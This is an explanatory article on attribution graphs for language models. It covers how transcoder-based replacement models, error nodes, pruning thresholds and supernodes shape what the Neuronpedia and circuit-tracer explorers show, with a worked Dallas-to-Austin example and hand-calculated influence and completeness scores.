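# Interactive exploration of attribution graphs, and what pruned graphs leave out

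## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, concepts that became active inside the model, and candidate outputs. Each arrow has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another node's value. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand.

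*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs in their present form, along with an interactive interface for browsing them. Later that year, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) described an open-source library that builds the same kind of graph for openly available models. Anyone can run the library from a browser on the website Neuronpedia.

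Each attribution graph depicts a substitute for the language model, not the model itself. The software builds a new substitute for every prompt, in a way that guarantees the same output as the original model. What a graph can leave out depends on how the substitute is built.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemma are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. This vector starts off the token's residual stream, a running total that passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP sublayer (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network) processes whatever has accumulated at that one token. Dunefsky,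 Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions at layer $l$ and token $t$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. After the last layer the model compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, called a logit. Since each sublayer only ever adds, the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers below. Attribution graphs depend on this fact.

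### Why features and not neurons

Neurons, the individual units of an MLP, are an obvious but poor choice of node for such a diagram, because most of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. Hanna and colleagues add that neurons' activations are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is really firing.

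Researchers therefore train a second network whose units, called features, are active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can name. This network has many more units than its input vector has dimensions, often at least 32 times as many, and its training penalizes activity. Together, these make a unit less likely to represent several unrelated things. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes.

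Dunefsky and colleagues tested how often a feature's strongest examples show a recognizable pattern. They took 50 random features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and mixed them with 50 from a rival method so that they could not tell which method each feature came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the original 50, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. That is encouraging, but the strongest examples are a lenient test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature fires.

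### Transcoders, per layer and across layers

The auxiliary network behind most attribution graphs is a transcoder. It takes the same input as one of the model's MLPs and learns to produce the same output, but it does so through sparse features. Dunefsky and colleagues took up this idea, which others had floated without exploring, and used it to trace circuits, meaning the chains of components that carry out some behavior. Their transcoder computes

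$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Every feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly it responds to the input $x$. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the output, scaled by that response. Training minimizes the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the total activation.

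The more familiar tool at the time was the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a vector from itself. It yields features of much the same quality, but it leaves the original MLP standing between one set of features and the next. Anyone who wants to know how an earlier feature affects a later one must then work through thousands of neurons, and the answer changes from input to input. A transcoder takes the MLP's place. Between a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$ at the same token, the effect shrinks to

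$$z_s(x)\,\left(f_{\text{dec},s} \cdot f_{\text{enc},t}\right)$$

that is, the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights alone, and one can learn something from it without looking at any text. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, the best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature apparently responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

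In a per-layer transcoder (PLT) like this one, features write only to the layer they read from. Ameisen and colleagues based their graphs on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the true output of the MLP there, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

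$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. A CLT's encoder works the same way as a PLT's. But while a PLT has one decoder matrix per layer, a CLT has a separate one from each layer to itself and to every later layer, and the features of all layers up to $\ell$ together reconstruct $y^{\ell}$.

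This is done because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a PLT produces a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT combines into features at layer 1. For one prompt of this type, the average path from token to output was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but combining features raises the risk that the substitute model uses different steps from the original.

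Training a CLT takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features, trained on more text, on the 9-billion version. Open tools have made CLTs practical for academic groups. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. Many researchers still settle for PLTs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer to study Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In a joint review from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found that CLTs generally did better, even at equal parameter counts, but that PLTs were not dramatically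 worse.

Neither kind reproduces the MLPs perfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a CLT with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### The local replacement model

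The simplest substitute for the original model replaces the MLPs in every layer with transcoders. At each layer, this replacement model computes feature activations and uses the reconstruction in place of the MLP's output, while attention runs as usual. It still works as a language model, but less well than the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on passages where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, the replacement model's top choice matched the original's in half of the cases. Errors compound because small errors in early layers distort the input to later ones.

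To study a single prompt, the software corrects the substitute until it matches the original exactly. The result, called the local replacement model, is built as follows.

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record every MLP output, every attention pattern (the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier one) and every normalization denominator. The denominators come from a rescaling that the model applies before its sublayers, in which it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size.
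2. Replace each MLP with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values, as constants.

This model's output matches the original's exactly because each layer's error term corrects that layer's reconstruction. At the first layer, reconstruction plus error gives $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$, the true MLP output. The second layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, and its own error term restores its true output. The same holds at each later layer, up to the logits.

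So the match is not evidence that the features explain anything. If a transcoder were trained so badly that none of its features ever fired, its reconstruction would be zero and the error terms would contain every MLP output in full. The local replacement model would still agree with the original on every logit, but the graph would contain only tokens, error terms and outputs, with no features to interpret. A good transcoder produces the same match and differs only in how much of $y$ comes from $\hat{y}$, so researchers score that share separately.

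The match also holds for only one prompt. The error terms and attention patterns are computed from that prompt, so the old values no longer fit if a word changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues similarly describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

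### Nodes, edges and a small sum

The freezing in step 4 makes each feature's preactivation in the local replacement model a linear function of its sources. The preactivation is the feature's response before the threshold applies, and it equals the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the rescaled residual stream. That stream is a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs and error terms, some of which arrived from other tokens through attention. Because the denominators and attention patterns are fixed, each contribution is only multiplied by constants on its way to the feature. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the preactivation splits into one number for each source.

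Those numbers are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are of four types:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each feature that is active at a given token position. The same feature can therefore appear several times.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and token position, which hold the error terms. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones.
- Output nodes for the likeliest next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

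Edges start at embedding, feature or error nodes and end at feature or output nodes. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. That weight adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that bypass other features, whether they run straight up the residual stream of one token or cross between tokens through attention heads. With a CLT it also adds up what the source writes at each layer below the target. Influence that travels through a third feature appears as a chain of two edges. For embedding and error nodes, which have no activation to multiply, the whole vector passes through the same linear routes. The preactivation of the target is then $h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$.

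An invented example, with round numbers, shows the sum at work:

| Source node | Activation | Linear weight | Edge into the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Feature B | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Token embedding | | | +0.3 |
| Error node | | | +0.6 |
| Preactivation of the target | | | 2.4 |

If the target feature's threshold is 2.0, it fires with an activation of 2.4. The inputs that a reader can interpret contribute only 1.8 of this, and the error node supplies the other 0.6, a quarter of the total. Without the error node, the feature would not have fired.

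Real graphs have many more terms. *Circuit Tracing* works through the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the matching initials, which feed features for "say DA_" and "say DAG". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues published for this prompt, one of the "say DA_" features has several dozen inputs. The three strongest come from a "digital" feature (+0.098), an "analyses" feature (+0.083) and the layer-12 error node at the final token (+0.071). Several inputs are negative, including one from a feature for saying a short acronym (−0.020).

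The equations in *Circuit Tracing* contain no bias terms, but many transcoders have them, including those in CLT-Forge. Biases add a constant that comes from no feature or token. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models that work with text and images, combines these constants into one number and leaves it out of the decomposition. A node's incoming edges then sum to its pre-activation only up to that constant.

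Computing the edges is efficient because a single backward pass through the model, the same operation that training uses to find gradients, gives all the edges into a target node. The pass stops at the MLP outputs, since the features and error nodes now account for those.

### Moving information and choosing where to look

Attention does two jobs, and the graph captures one of them. The output of a single head at token $t$ is

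$$\sum_{s \leq t} \alpha_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$, rescaled by the normalization. The matrix $W_{OV}$ (for output and value) fixes what the head copies from a token and in what form. The weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ make up the attention pattern, and they set how much the head draws on each token. The model computes them by comparing a query vector from token $t$ with a key vector from token $s$, hence the name QK. Interpretability researchers call the two halves the OV circuit and the QK circuit.

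Once the $\alpha$ values are treated as constants, the OV half is linear and fits into the edge weights. In the acronym graph, the edge from "Digital" at its own position to "say D_" at the end of the prompt runs through OV circuits. The QK half multiplies two residual streams together and passes the result through another nonlinear function. A plain sum can't represent this, so the graph omits it. The graph shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. Hanna and Ameisen state that the direct effects are exact, given the attention patterns and the normalization denominators.

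Freezing attention patterns probably leaves out the role of "National" in the acronym prompt. The word has almost no influence on the output in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by steering attention. Freezing was still the norm in 2026, for instance in CLT-Forge, although by then Neuronpedia also listed a tool that generates graphs with QK tracing.

### Where something can go missing

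Part of the computation can be lost at any of five stages between the original model and the picture a reader finally sees.

1. Reconstruction. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the error nodes. These push other nodes up and down, but nobody can interpret them or trace back beyond them. This loss at least has its own kind of node, so a reader can see where it occurs.
2. Fixed attention. A token or feature that mattered because it changed where some head looked gets no credit for it. No node or edge marks the gap.
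3. Inactive features. Graphs include only features that fired. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns a familiar name. Their silence is part of why the model answers, and by default it does not appear.
4. Pruning. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* remove about nine nodes in ten, at the price of roughly a fifth of the behavior explained.
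5. The reader's own grouping. Hundreds of nodes remain after pruning, and people merge those that seem to play the same role into supernodes. Three features in the acronym graph respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one because only the initial D matters on this prompt. They make these groupings by hand and expect to lose some information in the process. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior their simplified diagrams account for, since the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt.

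## How researchers navigate a graph in the public explorers

When someone uses an explorer, the software prunes the graph, and the reader selects and groups the nodes that seem to matter. These steps account for much of what the finished diagram leaves out.

### The tools and their dates

Ameisen and colleagues published interactive graphs and the code for the interface with their paper on 27 March 2025. Readers could explore graphs of the 18-layer research model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku but could not make new ones, because Anthropic has released neither model.

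On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship program, had written the circuit-tracer library, and that Decode Research had built a front end for it on Neuronpedia. The first models were Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B) and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The announcement describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

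At first Neuronpedia generated graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. In June 2025, its creator reported that users could also upload graphs made with other models or software, and could share any graph by copying its web address (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). In August, Lin announced a second model, Qwen3-4B, and a way to steer the model from the graph by changing a feature's activation and watching the output (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Prompts could have at most 64 tokens. For prompts longer than 16 tokens, an "Expand" switch spread the graph out so that the reader could scroll sideways. Version 0.2 of circuit-tracer, released at the same time, added support for CLTs.

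In November 2025, Neuronpedia added quality scores for each graph and a "Remix" button that lets users edit the prompt and generate a new graph (*Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). For Gemma-2-2B, the button also switches between PLTs and CLTs, so users can compare two substitutes for the model on the same prompt. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues extended circuit-tracer to any model in the Transformers library for which someone writes a short mapping, and Neuronpedia began to offer graphs for Gemma 3 (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna introduced graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with attention nodes (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has no later headline about circuit tracing up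 to October 2026, but Neuronpedia still featured the tool on its home page in late November.

People who install the library have more choice. One packaged copy, version 0.5.0, comes from another developer's fork of Hanna and colleagues' code. Its list of ready-made transcoders includes sets for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion. Of the models listed, only Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS have CLTs. Graphs made with these transcoders for any other model will be PLT graphs, which tend to have longer paths and repeated features.

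That version's default settings keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output and enough edges to account for 98%. They also cap the graph at 7,500 feature nodes. Hanna and colleagues offer such a cap because the number of active features grows with prompt length, which slows the computation and makes the graph too large to handle. On a prompt of 64 tokens, the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B give 1,664 combinations of layer and token, so the cap allows an average of fewer than five features per combination.

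### A session on the Dallas graph

The best-known public example starts from the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so a person would probably work out the state first and then recall its capital. Researchers can use the graph to look for signs that the model does something similar.

Hanna and colleagues use this prompt as a case study. Their text refers to a CLT with 2.5 million features, but the featured Neuronpedia graph they link to uses PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, with about 16,000 features per layer. The features described below therefore come from the PLTs.

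A user who wants to make such a graph clicks "New Graph", chooses a model and types the prompt, and the graph appears within seconds. It can have up to ten output nodes, which may not cover the usual 95% of the probability. For example, on a reworded version of the Dallas prompt, "Austin" had a probability of 44% and the five most likely tokens together had 65%. The fifth had only 3.6%, so ten output nodes could have covered at most about 83%, and the graph would have left the other continuations unexplained.

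The main pane arranges the nodes in a grid, with a column for each token of the prompt and a row for each layer. Information flows upward from the prompt tokens at the bottom to the candidate outputs at the top. A feature node's name consists of its layer, feature number and position. Node 20_15589_9, for example, is feature 15589 of layer 20 at position 9, the word "Dallas". The same feature also fired one token later, on "is", and appears there as a separate node.

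Clicking a node fills two more panes. One lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes to most. The other shows the texts on which the node's feature was most active and the output tokens it most strongly promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers that fire on a particular word are usually easy to name, as are features in late layers that promote a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features in the middle layers harder to name, and sometimes used a feature's neighbors in the graph to choose a label.

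Neuronpedia also supplies labels written by a language model, and these depend heavily on what information the model is given. For example, feature 5943 of layer 21 is active at the last token of the Dallas prompt. An older labeling method, based on the texts that activate the feature, described it as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Lin replaced this with a method that also uses the promoted tokens, and the new label was "cities". On the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues put the same feature in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". Their label fits the prompt best, but it is also the one most influenced by what they expected to find.

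Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, though they report mistakes of their own. When they labeled arithmetic features from example texts, they thought one represented sums ending in 5. They then plotted its activity over every two-digit addition problem and saw that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Most subjects have no such complete set of inputs for checking a label.

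The reader then follows the strongest edges back from "Austin", clicking its largest inputs, then their inputs, and so on down to the words of the prompt. To keep a node, the reader Ctrl-clicks or Cmd-clicks it, which pins it in a separate pane called the subgraph. Holding down G while clicking pinned nodes merges them into a group, and clicking the text below a group lets the reader rename it. The web address stores these choices, so anyone who opens the link sees the same selection.

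The link that Hanna and colleagues published stores 26 pinned nodes: the output "Austin", the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 feature nodes. They sorted 19 of the feature nodes into five groups and left the other three ungrouped.

| Group | Feature nodes | Layers | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 | "capital" |
| State | 2 | 0, 6 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 | "Dallas" |
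| Preposition followed by place name | 2 | 18, 19 | "is" |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 | "is" |

A feature that these readers associate with Texas is already active on the word "Dallas" in layer 4, which fits the idea that the model first identifies the state.

In the last step of the session, with at least one node pinned, the user clicks "Steer" and changes the strength of a feature or a whole group in the original model. When Lin pushed the "capital" group below zero, the output became "Texas". Pushing the Texas group below zero produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature from outside the graph produced "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues combined the two changes, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and raising California features to ten times their original values. They report that, on the reworded prompt, the probability of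 "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof, which seems right. They show that the Texas features affect which capital the model names, but not how. The features might act through the capital-city group, as the diagram suggests, or they might promote "Austin" directly while a separate path makes the model name some capital. Suppressing them would remove "Austin" in either case. The graph also gives no reason to expect Albany rather than any of the other 48 state capitals.

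### Supernodes

The groups in the table are supernodes. A graph needs them partly because similar features recur across layers. The six Texas nodes, for example, are separate features in six different layers, as one would expect from PLTs.

Another reason is that transcoders often divide a concept more finely than a reader would, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that fired on some of the prompts, and in larger CLTs the features were even narrower. A bigger transcoder reconstructs more of the model's computation, but the reader has to group more features.

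Researchers have no fixed rule for deciding which features to group. Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the prompt. In general, they want grouped features to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic methods, such as clustering features by their decoder vectors or connections, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

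The criteria leave plenty of room for judgment. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included under the label "Michael Jordan" a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name, because it was active on the name and seemed to contribute there. That is a reasonable choice for one prompt, but someone who sees only the label would not know that the feature responds to "synergy" at all.

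In the simplified diagrams, an arrow stands for the direct effect of a whole group. Since a feature's preactivation is a sum of its incoming edges, the effect of a group $S$ on a single target $t$ is the sum of the members' edges:

$$A_{S \to t} = \sum_{s \in S} A_{s \to t}$$

This step is exact, given the frozen attention patterns and normalization. If the target is also a group, $T$, the natural extension is to add up the effects on all of its members:

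$$A_{S \to T} = \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{s \in S} A_{s \to t}$$

The result is harder to interpret because the same total can come from one large push on a single member or from small pushes on all of them. A push of a given size may also be significant for one feature and minor for another whose typical activation is larger.

Adding the contributions of a group's members can also hide their individual effects. If two features in a group contribute +0.6 and −0.5 to a target, the group's arrow has a weight of +0.1 and looks unimportant, although removing either feature would change the target considerably. This is a practical reason to group features whose effects have the same sign. Grouping also hides the edges between members. The Texas group spans layers 4 to 20, and the grouped graph doesn't show whatever its early members do to activate the later ones.

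Grouping also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts. As Ameisen and colleagues note, another prompt may activate a different subset of the features in a category. Two diagrams can then both have a box labeled "Texas" but share no features.

### From raw graph to published diagram

People use the term "attribution graph" for four objects of very different sizes.

| Object | Size | What determines its contents |
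|---|---|---|
| Raw graph | Up to millions of edges, even for a short prompt | The prompt, the transcoders and any cap on nodes |
| Pruned graph | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges | The pruning thresholds |
| Pinned subgraph | 26 nodes in the Dallas example | The reader's selection |
| Diagram | 12 items in the Dallas example | The reader's groups and labels |

The pruning threshold greatly affects how many nodes remain in the graph. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues counted 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at their default of 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. The public link to the Dallas graph opens at 0.6, so visitors first see a more heavily pruned graph than the default would show.

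Readers can adjust the threshold in the explorer to hide more nodes, but they cannot restore nodes that circuit-tracer pruned before writing the viewer's files. To recover those, someone has to rerun the analysis or load the raw graph, if its maker saved a copy.

After pruning, a person chooses which features to pin and how to group them. Hanna and colleagues grouped the Dallas subgraph into 12 items: five supernodes, three single features, three words and the output. Lin's summary of the hypothesis is shorter, a chain of four steps from Dallas through Texas and "capital" to Austin. It omits the features about prepositions and place names, even though Hanna and colleagues pinned them.

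There is no standard test of how much of the model's behavior such a diagram accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this for theirs and asked readers to judge whether the groupings were sensible. Since November 2025, Neuronpedia has shown two scores at the bottom of the subgraph pane, both for the whole graph and for the pinned nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that does not come from error nodes. These scores give readers a rough measure of a selection, but neither depends on whether the labels are right.

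### What has a mark on the screen

Error nodes appear in the explorer. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, which defines the site's file format, gives them their own type, "mlp reconstruction error". They also appear among a node's inputs, as in the acronym graph. A reader who clicks on an error node finds no example texts.

People tend to leave out error nodes later, when they choose which nodes to pin. None of the 26 nodes in the Dallas subgraph is an error node, so an arrow between two boxes doesn't show how much of the target's input came from errors. The two scores reflect the total error, but not where in the diagram the errors matter most.

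A Neuronpedia link includes the pruning threshold; the address of the Dallas graph, for example, shows 0.6. But an uploaded file doesn't have to include the pruning settings or the limits used to generate the graph. Two uploaded graphs may look equally complete even if their makers used very different cutoffs.

A standard graph doesn't show effects on attention or inactive features. The cap of 7,500 leaves out further features, which a reader can't tell from inactive ones because both are missing from the grid. To find such gaps, a reader has to suspect them and run another experiment, such as comparing the graph with one for a slightly different prompt.

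The newer graphs with attention nodes show some of the missing effects on attention. Lin and colleagues draw these nodes as triangles. When a user selects one, a side panel lists the features that caused attention to move between the two positions. The list may include features that pruning removed from the grid, because the file format stores those separately.

### What counts of use can show

Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the launch. Lindsey and colleagues put the total at over 7,000 by 6 August. Interest had evidently slowed, since users made only about 2,000 more in those eight weeks. Both figures are well over a year old and exclude graphs made with an installed copy of the library.

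They also count every graph generated, whether or not anyone understood it. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyze a single prompt. At that rate, 7,000 graphs would take 14,000 hours, so most have probably never been fully analyzed. Birardi spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand. In May 2025, Anthropic published some graphs it had not yet analyzed, hoping others would find something in them.

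In practice, the tools help people come up with ideas about how a model reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe the graphs as sources of hypotheses for other experiments to test and refine. Several groups have independently rebuilt the method and obtained graphs that mostly make sense, though some parts are uninterpretable or missing. These results are good evidence that the procedure works as described and does not depend on one laboratory's code, but weaker evidence that any particular graph is correct, because groups using similar transcoders and the same frozen attention would tend to miss the same things.

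## What the graph's own scores say is missing

Neuronpedia's two scores, and the pruning that determines which nodes a visitor sees, all depend on influence. A node's influence is its share of the effect on the output, summed over every path through the graph. It is calculated from the edge weights alone, without running the model again. Ameisen and colleagues found that influence predicts the effect of switching a feature off better than the feature's activation does. But influence covers only effects that exist in the substitute model.

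### From edge weights to influence

The calculation starts from a table of edge weights, with a row for each target node and a column for each source node. The software takes the absolute value of every weight, so that pushing a node down counts as much as pushing it up, and then divides each row by its total. In the normalized matrix $A$, the entry $A_{t,s}$ is the fraction of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$.

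Nodes also affect the output through other nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the fractions along it, and multiplying $A$ by itself adds up these products for all two-step paths. $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because edges run only from earlier to later points in the model and no path can loop back. If the graph has several output nodes, the software weights each output $o$ by its probability $p_o$, so the influence of node $s$ is

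$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_o p_o\,B_{o,s}$$

An invented graph with five nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Its nodes are an input token E, an error node R, two features F1 and F2, and a single output L with a weight of 1.

| Target | From E | From R | From F1 | From F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| L | | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

F1 and F2 each have one edge to L, so their influences are 0.5 and 0.3. E reaches L only through the features, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. R has a direct edge to L as well as the two indirect paths, so its influence is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45.

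The replacement score is the tokens' influence divided by the combined influence of tokens and error nodes. Here that is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.55. Only 20% of L's direct input comes from R, but 45% of L's input originates at R when indirect paths are included.

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs and ignores where those inputs came from in turn. The share that does not come from R is 0.8 for L, 0.8 for F1 and 0.5 for F2. Weighting these by the nodes' influence, with 1 for the output itself, gives

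$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = \frac{1.35}{1.8} = 0.75$$

This average covers only nodes that have inputs. E and R have none, so no error flows into them, and a program that counted them as error-free would give 0.84 for the same graph. Completeness scores from two programs are comparable only if both use the same convention.

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving "partial credit", while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. A feature that gets most of its input from other features raises completeness, even if those features get most of their own input from error nodes. Those earlier errors lower the replacement score, because it traces paths all the way back to the input tokens.

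### The two pruning steps

Pruning removes nodes first and then edges. To prune nodes, the software ranks them by influence, adds up their influence from the top of the list and stops at a chosen share of the total, 0.8 by default. In the example, the ranking looks like this:

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.55 | 31% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 58% |
| R | 0.45 | 83% |
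| F2 | 0.30 | 100% |

The total influence is 1.8 rather than 1 because a path that runs through several nodes adds to the influence of each, so keeping 80% of the influence does not mean keeping 80% of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues write that their thresholds correspond only "very roughly speaking" to the share of influence on the output that pruning preserves.

To prune edges, the software recalculates the fractions among the surviving nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its fraction by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. An edge with a large fraction can therefore still be removed if its target has little influence on the output. In the example, four edges remain after F2 is removed, and the 98% threshold keeps them all. A 90% threshold would remove the edge from R to F1, and F1 would then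 appear to depend only on the token.

Ameisen and colleagues set their thresholds by hand, trying to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for people to interpret. They call the choice arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues use the same algorithm in circuit-tracer, but the sample code in their paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95, not 0.98. Their published graph of a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan opens at a node threshold of 0.7.

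The released versions of the algorithm also differ on whether to keep the node that crosses the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps nodes whose running share is at most the threshold, which excludes that node. The library's documentation, from Hanna and colleagues, describes the smallest set of nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold, which includes it. The difference hardly matters in a graph with thousands of nodes, but it does in the example, where R is the node at the boundary. The library's rule removes only F2. The pseudocode's rule also removes R, which leaves a chain from E through F1 to L with no error node, even though errors account for 45% of the output.

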